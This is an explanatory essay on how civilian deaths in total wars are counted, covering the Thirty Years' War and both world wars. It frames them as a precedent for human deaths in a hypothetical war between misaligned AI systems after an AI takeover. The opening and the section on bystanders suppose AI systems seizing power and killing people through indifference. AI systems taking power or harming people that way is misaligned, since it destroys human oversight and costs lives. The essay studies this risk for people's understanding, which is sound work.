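# Civilian deaths in total war as a precedent for human deaths in wars between AI systems

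## How deaths in war are counted and classified

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that powerful AI systems may fight one another, and that people could die in large numbers even if neither side was trying to kill them. No such war has happened, and the nearest precedent is civilian deaths in the largest wars between states, such as the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 and the two world wars. Civilians in those wars died of hunger, disease and broken infrastructure as well as from gunfire and bombs. If AI systems fought each other, would people die mainly as a by-product, and can anyone estimate from past wars how many would die?

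A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A war between AI systems is a violent struggle for power or resources between AI systems acting on their own aims. Two states fighting with autonomous weapons would not qualify, since people would still set the aims. A war between AI systems could follow an AI takeover, an outcome in which misaligned AI systems hold effectively all power. In a 2023 comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the researcher Paul Christiano said he thought such a war was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

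In a total war, states commit most of their economy and population, and attack those of the enemy. Historians have not agreed on a more exact definition. Chickering and Förster, in *Are We There Yet?*, look back on four volumes of essays that failed to settle one, and explain that historians usually treat total war as a model that real wars fit more or less well. Its features include huge armies, whole industrial economies working for the war, and extravagant war aims. Some historians think its most characteristic feature is the erasure of the line between soldiers and civilians. If factory workers matter to the war as much as soldiers do, the enemy has a reason to attack them. Even the Second World War fitted the model imperfectly. Combat hardly touched sub-Saharan Africa or the Western Hemisphere, and American consumer purchases rose by 12 percent between 1939 and 1944.

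### Direct, indirect and excess deaths

A direct death is caused by an act of violence in a war, such as a shooting, a bombing or a massacre. An indirect death is one from hunger, disease or lack of care that would not have happened without the war. Spagat and van Weezel (2018) give examples of indirect deaths in *Estimating Indirect War Deaths Directly*. Disease spreads after someone sabotages a water purification plant, or a heart patient dies while the ambulance driver hesitates at the edge of a battle zone.

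Real deaths can be hard to classify. Every Casualty's *Direct and indirect conflict deaths*, written for people who keep records of the dead, counts a death in a road accident with a military vehicle as indirect, although the victim did not lack food or care. Lists of causes of death can also include very few deaths from starvation, even during a famine. Malnutrition by itself causes few deaths, according to Checchi and Roberts (2005) in *Interpreting and using mortality data in humanitarian emergencies*, a primer for relief workers. Most malnourished people who die in a food crisis die of severe diarrhoea and dehydration, and others die of malaria or chest infections.

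In principle an investigator could look into each non-violent death and ask whether the war caused it. Spagat and van Weezel point out that this is slow and expensive, and that many deaths would still fall somewhere between yes and no. Most researchers therefore compare totals. They estimate how many people died, subtract the number who would have died anyway, and call the remainder excess deaths. The death rate that they assume for the same people and period without the war is the baseline. Three formulas follow:

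excess deaths = observed deaths − baseline deaths

indirect deaths = excess deaths − direct deaths

indirect-to-direct ratio = indirect deaths ÷ direct deaths

In a hypothetical region of a million people, 10 in every 1,000 die in an ordinary year, or 10,000 people. In a year of war, the rate rises to 25 per 1,000 and 25,000 people die, 3,000 of them by violence. Excess deaths are 25,000 minus 10,000, or 15,000. Subtracting the 3,000 violent deaths leaves 12,000 indirect deaths, four for every direct one.

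Now suppose the region was poorer than the researchers thought and its true baseline was 14. Excess deaths fall to 11,000, indirect deaths to 8,000 and the ratio to about 2.7, although the war itself is the same. The whole correction comes out of the indirect deaths because the number of violent deaths doesn't change. The table shows two more variations.

| Baseline per 1,000 a year | Direct deaths | Excess deaths | Indirect deaths | Ratio |
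|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 | 4.0 |
| 14 | 3,000 | 11,000 | 8,000 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 17,000 | 14,000 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 | 1.5 |

In the last row the baseline is back at 10, but the count of violent deaths missed half of them. The total already included the missing 3,000, so the subtraction wrongly classified them as indirect deaths. An undercount of violent deaths therefore raises the ratio's numerator and lowers its denominator. This error is realistic. *Behind the numbers*, a chapter in the 2005 yearbook of the research group Small Arms Survey, estimated that the true number of direct conflict deaths was probably two to four times the reported number, mainly because global counts relied on incomplete media reports. A ratio that takes excess deaths from a survey and violent deaths from newspapers is likely to be too high.

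### Where the baseline comes from

The usual baseline assumes that, without the war, the death rate would have stayed at its level just before the war. This can be too high or too low. In many countries death rates were falling before the war and might have kept falling, as *A method for small-area estimation of population mortality* points out. The baseline is then too high, and the estimate misses some of the deaths the war caused. It also misses people who die after the count ends, for instance of tuberculosis they caught in a displacement camp years earlier. If the pre-war death rate was unusually high, the same method can yield a negative number of indirect deaths. Spagat and van Weezel warn against concluding from such a result that the war saved lives.

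Sometimes there is hardly any pre-war death rate to carry forward, because the last census may be decades old or the crisis may have lasted so long that nobody knows what was normal. *Inferring the impact of humanitarian responses on population mortality* gives the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia and Afghanistan as examples. Researchers then often borrow a regional average, and this choice can greatly change the estimate of deaths due to the war. In *Civil war and death in Yemen*, the wartime rate in surveys was 0.20 deaths per 10,000 people a day and the survey-based baseline was 0.19, a gap of 0.01. The standard regional baseline of 0.16 would have made the gap four times as wide. *Mortality among populations affected by armed conflict in northeast Nigeria* dealt with the problem more openly by setting out likely, best and worst cases for life without the crisis. Its likely case assumed,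 among other things, no price inflation, no displacement by the conflict, and vaccination at the level of the rest of the country.

Relief agencies mostly quote deaths per 10,000 people a day, as the Yemen study does. One death per 10,000 a day is about 36 per 1,000 a year, and Checchi and Roberts give it as a common threshold for declaring an emergency. The invented region's rate of 25 per 1,000 a year would be below that threshold, even though it is two and a half times the normal rate. Low rates can add up to large tolls if they last. When 400,000 Kurds fled northern Iraq in the spring of 1991, their death rate peaked at 10.4 per 10,000 a day, and about 6,200 more people died than would have in normal times. In northern Uganda in 2005, the average rate was only 1.54 per 10,000 a day, but it lasted seven months in a displaced population of 1.3 million, and there were about 28,000 excess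 deaths.

Spagat and van Weezel's paper is about another weakness in the subtraction, which is that researchers usually publish a margin of error for total excess deaths but not for indirect deaths. A 2013 survey of Iraq by Amy Hagopian and colleagues estimated 405,000 excess deaths between 2003 and 2011, with a range from 48,000 to 751,000, and attributed more than 60 percent of them to violence. That leaves roughly 160,000 indirect deaths. Spagat and van Weezel calculated a range for that figure of minus 210,000 to plus 410,000. They think the true number is probably above zero, but the survey alone cannot establish that.

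They propose leaving out violent deaths from the start and comparing non-violent death rates before and during the war. In the invented region, that rate rises from 10 to 22 per 1,000, and the increase of 12 per 1,000 again gives 12,000 deaths. The two methods always agree when the data are perfect, but with real data the direct comparison at least has its own margin of error. It still depends on the baseline.

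### Cause, intention and membership

A common claim is that war kills civilians mainly by indirect means. LSHTM (2018), from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, states that most deaths attributable to crises appear to be indirect, except in high-intensity wars such as those in Syria and Iraq. How a person died (by violence or by deprivation), whether anybody intended the death, and whether the victim belonged to a belligerent are separate questions. Even if most civilian deaths are indirect, it does not follow that most of the dead were innocent third parties whom nobody meant to harm, because an indirect death can be intended and a civilian can belong to a belligerent.

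A siege shows clearly that the cause of a death is separate from the intention behind it. The German siege of Leningrad lasted 872 days and ended in January 1944. According to the history magazine HistoryNet, more than a million inhabitants died from starvation and cold as well as from bombs and shells. Those who starved died indirectly, but their hunger was deliberate. In February 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal heard a German order on the treatment of Soviet cities, under which commanders were to drive out the inhabitants with artillery and air raids and could not take responsibility for feeding them "at the expense of the German home-land" (trial transcript, Harvard Law School, 1946). In a statement in the same transcript, a German gun commander said all the crews knew that the bombardment was meant to wipe out the civilian population.

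The rest of the evidence, including the gunner's statement, shows that the army wanted the city's people gone. The order's sentence about food does not show this by itself, because an army that merely had other uses for its grain could have written it. The bodies look the same whether a besieger wants the inhabitants dead, wants to starve them into surrender, or wants a road or a harvest and does not care what happens to the people who depended on it. Russian forces tried to starve people into surrender at Mariupol in 2022, if Global Rights Compliance's *Starved into Submission* (2026) is right that they cut off electricity, water and food as a method.

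Lawyers also disagree about when starvation is a war crime. In *Criminalizing Starvation in an Age of Mass Deprivation in War*, the legal scholar Dannenbaum argues that the crime lies mainly in the act of deprivation, disputing the common view that the attacker must set out to use civilian suffering as a weapon. Courts have not yet decided how deprivation and intent are related, according to *Applying a Systems Lens to Starvation as a Method of Warfare* (Armed Groups and International Law, 2026).

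Official statistics partly merge cause with intention. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), which sets the rules for its count of conflict deaths, classifies deaths as direct if they result from "intentional killing using starvation" or the denial of essential goods, such as when soldiers stop an ambulance at a checkpoint. Under that rule, most of the people who starved in Leningrad would count as direct rather than indirect deaths, and the siege's ratio of indirect to direct deaths would fall sharply even though the total stayed the same. The rule makes sense for holding someone responsible, but for studying what deprivation does to a population, it is better to reserve "direct" for deaths from acts of violence and consider intention separately.

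The same rules recommend recording each victim's status, with categories such as civilian and member of the armed forces. These categories separate people who fight from people who do not, so "civilian" covers both people who belong to a belligerent and bystanders, who belong to none. A seamstress in wartime Leningrad was a civilian but not a bystander, because her state was at war and the enemy treated her as part of it. A fisherman in a neutral port who goes hungry because two foreign navies have stopped the grain ships is both a civilian and a bystander. Most civilians who die in a total war are probably closer to the seamstress, since total war draws in whole populations.

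This matters for a war between AI systems because one worry is that people would die as a by-product of the systems' indifference. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a post that looks for historical parallels to AI risk, argues that human preferences could stop mattering even to a system that isn't hostile, because people could no longer enforce them. Leningrad is a poor guide to such harm because its besiegers had reasons to want its people dead or gone, and a belligerent that had no quarrel with people and no need of them would not. Deaths that nobody aimed at are a better guide. An army may carry out a requisition, the taking of food, animals, fuel or transport from civilians, because its soldiers are hungry, and the village starves whether or not the army wishes it harm. "Unintended" has to include deaths that the belligerent foresaw and ignored, since an indifferent and intelligent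 one would foresee many of the deaths it caused.

Bystanders are the closest match for people in a war between AI systems because they don't belong to a belligerent. Belonging to one makes people targets, but it also gives their government reason to keep them fed and working. Chickering and Förster note that Germans at home suffered much less during most of the Second World War than they might have, because of what their government took from occupied Europe. If machines did all the fighting and work, people might no longer be targets, but they might also lose that protection. However, unintended deaths among bystanders are the deaths that past records are least likely to identify separately. A burial register may give only a name and a date, and an excess-death estimate doesn't include names.

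Evidence of deaths in the Thirty Years' War comes from burial registers and chronicles, but often there is only an estimate of population loss. Population loss is the fall in a population between two dates, so it includes emigration and births that did not happen as well as deaths. Population statistics and famine histories cover the world wars, and household surveys cover many wars since 1990. The evidence on wars that nobody has fought comes from simulations, though for wars between AI systems there are mostly only arguments.

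## Burial registers and chronicles: the Thirty Years' War

The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, when Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Catholic Habsburg king. It grew into a struggle over the political and religious order of the Holy Roman Empire, which consisted of some 300 territories in what are now Germany, Austria, the Czech Republic and parts of their neighbours. Spain, Denmark, Sweden and France also entered the war, which ended in 1648 with the Peace of Westphalia.

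It is debatable whether the Thirty Years' War was a total war. Wilson, in *Was the Thirty Years War a 'Total War'?*, gives complete mobilisation as one of the usual criteria, but the roughly 210,000 soldiers in the field at the end of the war equalled less than 2 percent of Germany's pre-war population. Wilson (2010), in *The Thirty Years War*, nevertheless considers the loss of life proportionally far higher than in either world war.

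### How many people Germany lost

The disputed figure comes from the German historian Günther Franz, who gathered a very large number of local population studies and published the results in 1940. Franz put the loss at about 40 percent in the countryside and 33 percent in the towns. Germany had perhaps 15 million people in 1618, so this means a loss approaching 6 million. Franz wrote that these people had fallen victim to the war and epidemics, but the local studies compared the population before and after the war, so the 6 million is a population loss rather than a number of deaths.

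Outram (2001) argues in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare and the Military Mortality Crises* that deaths explain most of the population loss. Emigration was probably minor. In the Dutch city of Leiden, the German-born share of burgesses rose from about 8 to 19 percent, but the total number of burgesses was small. The case that fewer births explain little of the loss is weaker. In the Hessian village of Grandenborn, baptisms fell to about 60 percent of their earlier level in the ten years after 1626, and to less than 25 percent in the ten years after a second disaster in 1636. Some of that drop reflects the deaths of potential parents, but every missing child still adds to Franz's total.

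Franz's critics put the loss at 15 to 20 percent, figures that Outram calls "apparently pulled out of thin air". They objected that many of the local studies counted households, which may have grown larger as survivors moved in together, that communities had reason to look small in a tax survey, and that Franz never explained how he got from local losses to a national one. Outram accepts the last objection but rejects the others, because households would have had to grow implausibly large to account for the loss, and tax collectors knew about evasion and had a strong incentive to correct for it.

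Burial registers provide a check that does not depend on taxes. Edward Eckert examined 807 parish registers from central Europe and added printed records, which gave death figures for about 850 communities between 1560 and 1640. For five German provinces in the worst years, 1631 to 1636, Eckert found mortality of the same order of magnitude as Franz's losses. The comparison is loose because Eckert measured deaths over six years, while Franz measured net loss over thirty. Still, Eckert's figures make a loss as low as 15 percent hard to believe for those provinces, though they may have been among the worst hit.

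Newer work has improved the figures for towns. In *Urban population in Germany, 1500–1850*, Pfister (2020) assembled data on 412 towns and found that the 58 with the best records lost 34 percent of their people between 1618 and 1644. The full set lost 33 percent by 1650, the same as Franz's figure, though Pfister filled some gaps by assuming that poorly documented towns had the same population trend as the others. In *The Thirty Years’ War and the Decline of Urban Germany*, Gierok (2023) found an average loss of 25 percent in 111 towns. Gierok's observations date from between 1600 and 1674, so they may include some of the recovery after the war.

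Fewer than one German in ten lived in a town of 5,000 people or more, and nobody has done the same for the countryside. *Economic Growth in Germany, 1500–1850* (Pfister 2022) gives a national loss of about 40 percent, but this is Franz's estimate again. It comes from a series in *The Population History of Germany* (Pfister and Fertig 2010), in which the population falls from 17.2 million in 1618 to 10.0 million in 1650, within wider borders than Franz's 15 million implies. The 1618 figure is an extrapolation from growth in the 1590s, and the 1650 figure is a conjecture from Franz's survey. A reference map from German History in Documents and Images, *Estimated Casualties during the Thirty Years' War* (2025), lists Franz and Pfister as its two sources, although Pfister's estimate is based on Franz's.

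Wages give some indirect support for a large loss. Pfister, Riedel and Uebele, in *Real Wages and the Origins of Modern Economic Growth in Germany*, found that real wages rose dramatically during the war and attributed the whole rise to the fall in population. But any large loss would make workers scarce and expensive, so it is hard to tell from wages whether the loss was 20 percent or 40 percent.

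Wilson now gives the most serious low estimate, in which about 1.8 million soldiers and at least 3.2 million civilians died and the Empire's population fell by at least a fifth. *‘If you make the people run away, you will starve’* (Pert 2024) gives a loss of 15 to 20 percent and five million deaths, just under two-thirds of them civilian, and cites Wilson for the range. Gierok calls Wilson's figure of a fifth the most conservative estimate and notes that most others are between 30 and 40 percent. Evidence from the registers and the towns supports the higher range. Most people lived in villages, however, and the national figure for village losses still depends on Franz's judgement about how typical the local studies were.

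### Battle, plague and hunger in the records

Some historians have put battle casualties above two million, which would explain a good part of even Franz's estimate of the population loss. This figure goes back to a method of the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who applied casualty rates from major battles to whole armies, as if every soldier fought in one major battle each year. But major battles involved only some 30,000 to 70,000 men, and most casualties were wounded men who lived. Boris Urlanis, who studied the effects of war on population, estimated that nearly 200,000 men on all sides were killed in battle and twice as many died of disease. Outram excludes soldiers who would have died in those years anyway, and estimates half a million excess deaths among all soldiers, perhaps a quarter of a million of them German. By these lower estimates, battle deaths explain no more than about 5 percent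 of the population loss.

The 5 percent figure is uncertain, because Wilson's estimate of 1.8 million dead soldiers is three times Urlanis's. Still, if disease caused two-thirds of soldiers' deaths, as Urlanis thought, battle would account for 600,000 of Wilson's five million dead, or 12 percent.

Soldiers also killed civilians, though the local registers record few such deaths. Swedish soldiers murdered 30 civilians in Landsberg am Lech in 1632 and 1633, and the registers of three other Bavarian towns attribute 7, 13 and 40 deaths to soldiers. Naumburg, in Saxony, had 8,900 people when the war began and fewer than half as many by 1645. The lists there record only 18 people killed by soldiers, according to a review of Wilson's work in the magazine Chronicles, although the Swedes had sacked the town for a week. Registers probably miss many killings, since a priest could not record a body that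 nobody brought in from the woods. In Hesse-Kassel in the later 1630s, civilians caught in the open by soldiers were almost certain to die. But even if soldiers killed ten times as many people in Naumburg as the lists show, those 180 deaths would be a small part of a population loss of more than 4,400.

To find out what killed the rest, Outram used a catalogue that Gottfried Lammert compiled in 1890 from chronicles, church books and town records. It lists outbreaks of mass death in Germany between 1600 and 1650 by place. Outram took every fourth page reference in its index of places, which yielded 348 reports for the war years.

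| Reported cause, 1618–1648 | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plague | 224 | 64% |
| Hunger or destitution | 43 | 12% |
| Typhus and similar fevers | 15 | 4% |
| Smallpox, measles and similar | 9 | 3% |
| Military action | 9 | 3% |
| Dysentery and similar | 8 | 2% |
| Unknown or other | 40 | 12% |

The sample counts reports from places, so it does not show how many people died of each cause. A village that buried thirty people counts as much as a city that buried ten thousand. In 1611, seven years before the war, the sample has 40 reports of mass death, nearly all from plague or unnamed disease. It has 42 for 1634, the worst year of the war, though hardly anyone thinks the two years were equally deadly.

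Outram's coding also affects the shares. When a place had several reported causes, Outram recorded hunger ahead of any disease, which if anything makes hunger look more common. "Military action" covers only reports that mention soldiers and give no further cause, such as "plundered", so a town that suffered both a massacre and the plague would probably appear under plague. Lammert was also mainly interested in epidemics and accepted his sources uncritically, though they could be very inaccurate. The defenders of Hanau told an English visitor that 22,000 people had died of plague there in seven weeks, in a town that normally held at most 3,000, plus refugees and a garrison.

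The dates in the catalogue are more useful than the shares. The sample contains no reports of hunger before 1623 and only a few from the 1620s. They became more frequent after Sweden entered the war, reached nine in 1634 and continued for the rest of the decade. Almost half of the wartime reports fall in the six years from 1632 to 1637.

### Why so many people starved or fell ill

Outram compares three models of how war raised civilian mortality. In the "synergy" model, hunger weakens people, and they die of infections they might otherwise have survived. In the "hunger" model, they starve to death. In the "transmission" model, troops and refugees spread disease to people, hungry or not, who would otherwise have escaped it.

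Outram largely rejects the synergy model. Plague killed the well-fed rich as well as the poor, and nobody has shown that malnutrition makes it worse. Lice spread typhus among people crowded together in the cold, which is enough to explain why it so often accompanied famine. Diarrhoeal diseases are the only ones for which there is good evidence that hunger makes people more vulnerable, and they were among the rarest in Lammert's catalogue.

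If hunger did not kill through disease, many of the hungry must have starved to death. The best witness is William Crowne, who crossed Germany in 1636 with an English ambassador and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. At Mainz, people fought so desperately for food from the ambassador's ship that some fell into the Rhine. Crowne describes such people as starving and never as sick, and treats plague as an ordinary hazard of travel. His account is good evidence of the extent of hunger but weaker evidence of the causes of death. Checchi and Roberts report that most deaths among malnourished people in modern food crises are from diarrhoea and other infections, and a passing traveller would hardly have noticed whether people were dying of infection or starvation.

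Of the explanations for the deaths, the spread of disease by armies has the firmest support. The great plague epidemic of the 1630s began in the south, spread east and north in broadly the same directions as the armies, and died out on the Baltic coast in 1639. Only 5 of about 800 parish registers from those years show no serious rise in deaths. A regional loss of 10 to 15 percent had counted as severe in earlier epidemics, but losses in this one often approached or passed 40 percent. Fleas travelled in soldiers' bedding and baggage. Late in the war the armies needed about 40,000 horses to move, as many as all ordinary road haulage in Germany used before the railways. Outram sees no reason to think that the disease itself had become deadlier and concludes that it reached more places. A war between AI systems may not spread disease this way, because machines would not carry fleas.

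Fleeing civilians also spread disease. In January 1622 the authorities in Strasbourg counted 9,812 adult refugees, and by Lammert's account a fifth of the refugees died within a few months. In March 1636 the authorities estimated 30,000 refugees, almost the population of a major German city. Famine took hold, and the magistrate expelled the refugees and banned grain exports. Mulhouse, a smaller town in the same region, sheltered between 1,500 and 1,800 refugees in 1638. Many slept in stables or in the street, and the town buried its dead in mass graves. At Ulm, according to Pert, refugees made up almost 40 percent of the population in November 1634. They helped to bring in the plague, and within months it was so common that the council stopped funeral sermons for its victims.

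### From taking food to destroying it

The armies' need for food does not obviously explain why Germany starved. The military historian Martin van Creveld calculated that in well-developed farming areas an army of 60,000 on the march would have needed only a small share of local output. The armies were also small compared with the population, even if camp followers sometimes outnumbered the soldiers several times over. Van Creveld's result may not apply to the poorer regions. Pert cites an estimate that an army without stores needed about 35 inhabitants per square kilometre to supply its bread, and Pfister and Fertig report a rough average of 30 for Germany in 1600. Many districts would therefore have struggled to feed an army even before the war depopulated them.

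Outram's own explanation is that relations between soldiers and peasants broke down. Armies could not bring much food from abroad, so they had to get it from the people around them. The orderly way to do this was the contribution system, in which a commander set an amount in cash or goods for each community and left local leaders to collect it. That required officials and a stable occupation. The Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus took two years to set up a financial administration in Germany, and two years later the Swedes were in retreat. When contributions failed, the troops went looking for food themselves. Many were mercenaries who had joined on a promise of plunder, so their commanders could hardly punish them for taking it. Few shared a language or had family ties with the villagers.

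Peasants killed plunderers, and soldiers burned villages in revenge and went from taking food to destroying it. Near Colmar in 1635, the soldier Peter Hagendorf and his comrades harvested what they could, then rode through the remaining crops and burned them, as Pert recounts from Hagendorf's diary. Villagers learned to flee, and Hans Heberle, a shoemaker from a village near Ulm, fled to the city 28 times between 1631 and 1648. Each flight could leave nobody to sow or harvest. Flight also left fewer people to meet the same demands. Grandenborn had 82 households in 1618 and 15 in 1639, and those who stayed complained that they were paying the whole village's share. When they could not pay, the soldiers became more violent and more people left. The armies went hungry too, and in late 1635 imperial troops in Lorraine had to abandon their artillery because they had eaten the draught animals.

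Evidence from towns is rather different. Gierok finds payments to armies in nearly all the city account books of the period and holds that plunder was not the preferred way to finance an army. Munich, for instance, paid the Swedes 300,000 Reichstaler in 1632 to avoid a sack. This is compatible with Outram's account because the books come from cities, and a walled city with a treasury could buy protection when a village often could not. Hamburg, which stayed essentially neutral, had become Germany's largest city by 1662.

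Outram's main test case is the English Civil Wars of the 1640s, whose effect on population was close to zero. England had armies and, from 1647 to 1649, a food shortage, but soldiers and civilians shared a language, and there were fewer atrocities and far fewer people fled than in the Thirty Years' War. Outram acknowledges that the English wars were also shorter and the country richer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of good relations between soldiers and civilians. It does show that a long war of that period could pass without a demographic disaster. *The Demographic Impact of Early Modern Warfare* (Outram 2002) argues more broadly that the fighting itself caused little of the extreme civilian mortality in the century's longer land wars.

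Few of these deaths were intentional. Sieges killed thousands, including perhaps 8,000 people at Breda, but most ended quickly, and armies seldom laid waste to whole regions on purpose. Commanders needed peasants alive for their labour, taxes and knowledge of the roads, but they often had little control over their men or sympathy for civilians. One Swedish colonel wrote that he would rather the devil twisted the civilians' necks than lose a single soldier. Most of the German deaths were therefore more like those caused when an army requisitions supplies than those caused by deliberate starvation, as at Leningrad.

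### How much of the loss was due to the war

Seventeenth-century Germans died of plague and hunger in peacetime too. Epidemics came to central Europe about every ten years. In 1630 and 1631, plague killed an average of 40 percent of the people in 17 northern Italian cities. There was a war in the region, but none of the cities was under siege. Karl Kisskalt, a historian of epidemics, argued from this outbreak that plague would have devastated Germany even without the war. Harvests also failed across Europe in 1635.

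Some of the timing suggests that the war caused hunger. Reports of hunger rose before the harvest failure of 1635, and Lammert described the harvest of 1634 as sufficient only in "areas spared by troops and mice". In 1648 people still went hungry even though the harvest was generally good.

To estimate how Germany's population would have changed without the war, Outram uses the demographer Alberto Palloni's simulations of a population hit by random disasters over fifty years. The population shrinks by 37 percent if the crises are frequent, severe and long, and grows by 3 percent if they are rare, mild and short. Outram thinks Germany would have fallen somewhere between and takes the midpoint, a loss of 17 percent, as a guide. Franz's estimate of the actual loss is about 40 percent in only thirty years, so the war must have made a large difference.

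The midpoint of this very wide range is probably too pessimistic. Within the borders that Pfister and Fertig use for their long series, Germany's population grew by more than three-quarters despite regular plague, from 7.2 million in 1500 to 12.8 million in 1600. Growth may have been slowing by 1618, but there is no sign in that record that the country was about to lose a sixth of its people.

Outram's figures give a rough ratio of indirect to direct deaths. If Franz's 6 million are the excess deaths and the 250,000 excess deaths of German soldiers are the direct deaths, then 5.75 million deaths were indirect, or 23 for every direct one. If the population of 15 million would have fallen by 17 percent, or 2.55 million, even in peacetime, the war accounts for 3.45 million deaths, and the ratio falls to about 13.

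Both figures are flawed. The 6 million includes missing births and emigrants, which makes the ratio too high. It also includes civilians killed by soldiers, who should count as direct deaths. But most of the 250,000 soldiers died of disease. By Urlanis's proportions, only about 80,000 fell in battle, and using that number would roughly triple the ratio. Foreign soldiers who died in Germany are not counted. The peacetime correction uses a 17 percent loss over fifty years, but the war lasted thirty. Spread evenly, the loss over thirty years is about 10 percent, which gives a ratio of 17.

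The next table repeats the calculation with the critics' lower population losses and a different assumed peacetime trend. The other inputs, 15 million people and 250,000 soldiers, stay the same.

| Population loss | Peacetime gain of 3% | No peacetime change | Peacetime loss of 10% | Peacetime loss of 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Franz) | 25 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 20% | 13 | 11 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 15% | 10 | 8 | 2 | below zero |

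With a loss of 20 percent and Outram's peacetime midpoint, the indirect deaths no longer outnumber the direct ones. With a loss of 15 percent, the war appears to have saved lives, an absurd result of the kind Spagat and van Weezel warn against taking literally. Even with Franz's loss, the ratio is only 0.8 if peacetime losses would have been 37 percent, the bottom of Palloni's range. Germany's earlier growth is a reason to prefer the two left-hand columns, where the ratio runs from 8 to 25.

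Wilson's totals give a much lower figure for a related comparison, with 3.2 million dead civilians to 1.8 million dead soldiers, or less than two to one. Wilson counts the whole Empire and soldiers of every nationality, so the two calculations do not cover the same people. But much of the gap comes from the number of soldiers who died. Most of them died of disease, and parish registers are a poor source for men who fell ill on the march.

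## Population statistics: what killed civilians in the two world wars

By 1914 most European states held censuses and registered deaths, so historians of the world wars have far more data than historians of the Thirty Years' War. The records are much better for soldiers than for civilians, however, because armies needed to know how many men they had left. Civilian officials buried people without asking whether the war had killed them, and no office registered civilian deaths due to the First World War, as the historian Antoine Prost explains in 1914-1918-online's *War Losses* (2014). Prost collected three published estimates of British civilian deaths, which are about 31,000, 109,000 and 600,000. Estimates for the Ottoman Empire run from 2 million to 4.2 million. Prost seriously doubts that such figures are worth much.

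### Working out how many people are missing

Where nobody counted the dead, historians estimate how many people should have been alive after the war and compare that with how many were. The Soviet Union is the best-documented example, but the comparison is prone to error there because the censuses were taken twenty years apart, in 1939 and 1959, the borders moved in between, and officials had inflated the first census. Stalin announced 7 million war dead and Khrushchev later raised the number to 20 million, but both figures were invented. The government first commissioned a full audit under Gorbachev, from the demographers Andreev, Darskii and Khar'kova. Harrison (2017) sets out their arithmetic in *Counting the Soviet Union's War Dead*.

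| Step | Millions |
|---|---|
| Official census population, January 1939 | 170.6 |
| Minus errors and fabrication | −2.1 |
| Plus people gained through border changes | +20.3 |
| Plus natural growth to mid-1941 | +7.9 |
| Population on 1 July 1941 | 196.7 |
| Minus those still alive at the end of 1945 | −159.5 |
| Deaths among people born before the war | 37.2 |
| Minus deaths expected at the rates of 1940 | −11.9 |
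| Excess deaths among people born before the war | 25.3 |
| Plus excess deaths among children born during it | +1.3 |
| All excess deaths | 26.6 |

An estimate of war deaths has to agree with the figures for starting population, births, normal deaths and survivors, so rival estimates can be tested. In 2017 the Russian researcher Igor Ivlev put Soviet war deaths at 42 million, 15 million more than the standard estimate. To reach that total, Ivlev needed 8.3 million more people alive in 1941 and 5.2 million fewer normal deaths, along with smaller changes to births and survivors. Harrison shows that Ivlev added some 5 million soldiers to a population total that already included them, and rejects the estimate.

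The roughly 2.7 million people who left Soviet territory during the war and survived elsewhere are harder to account for. Harrison (2003), in *Counting Soviet Deaths in the Great Patriotic War*, thought the demographers had probably counted these emigrants as dead, and subtracted them to get 23.9 million deaths. By 2017 Harrison was citing a different reading, in which the figure for border changes already allowed for the emigrants, and stood by 26 to 27 million. According to *A Note on Viktor Zemskov's Estimate of Soviet Fatalities* (Orton, 2025), the historian Viktor Zemskov called part of the civilian toll a "statistical fraud" that included natural deaths and emigrants. His complaint about emigrants is more serious than the one about natural deaths, which looks weak because the demographers subtracted 16 million such deaths, including those of infants.

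Excess deaths can also be too low. Someone whom a sniper shot in 1941 might have died under a tram in 1943, and the subtraction removes one death for the tram although the war did the killing. In Harrison's 2003 paper, *d* is the chance of dying from peacetime causes over the four years, *k* is the chance that the war kills a person who faces no other risk, and *m* is the total chance of dying. Nobody can die twice, so the overlap has to come off:

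m = d + k − dk, and therefore k = (m − d) ÷ (1 − d)

Of the 194 million people who were alive in 1941 and did not emigrate, 17.8 percent died and 6.1 percent would have died anyway. That makes *k* 12.4 percent, or 24.1 million people, compared with 22.6 million by simple subtraction. The 24.1 million is an upper limit, which would be correct if the war had killed all its victims on the first day, before any of them could die of other causes. With infants included, the range is 23.9 to 25.8 million. The correction is small even in a war this deadly, and in most wars it would be negligible.

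None of this separates civilians from soldiers, so historians get the civilian figure by subtracting military deaths from the total. If the military count is too low, the civilian count is too high by the same amount, and vice versa. The standard military figure of 8.6 or 8.7 million comes from a team under G. F. Krivosheev. Meduza's *27 million lives lost* (2025) notes that Russia's statistics service and Western historians still cite it, though some dispute the data. Subtracting that figure leaves about 18 million civilian deaths. A rival Russian estimate of 19.4 million military deaths would leave 7 million.

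For much of Asia, historians lack the census data to calculate war deaths properly. China held its first modern census in 1953, and estimates of its war dead between 1937 and 1945 range from 14 to 20 million. The Dutch East Indies held a census in 1930, but the next came in 1961, in independent Indonesia. Estimates of excess deaths on Java alone range from 1.3 to 2.4 million. Death registers are not a reliable substitute, because they could miss most of the victims of a disaster even in a well-organised country. Estimates from Japan's registers put its deaths in the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 at no more than 481,000. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, instead used population counts for each prefecture and found a loss of about 2 million people. That figure may include some missing births, but these could hardly explain a fourfold difference.

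### From 35 million civilian deaths to 65 million

One widely used estimate gives 9.7 million civilian deaths in the First World War and 25.5 million in the Second, about 35 million in all. In *The Hidden Victims* (2024), Cormac Ó Gráda, an economic historian of famine, argues that the true number was around 65 million, with perhaps 30 million of those deaths due to famine. The book is the first attempt to measure civilian deaths from all causes in both wars.

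The old figure of 25.5 million civilian deaths in the Second World War is almost certainly too low. The Soviet calculation gives about 18 million, and even the low estimates for China imply another 12 million. Those two countries alone exceed the old figure, without counting Poland, Germany, Yugoslavia or the European colonies.

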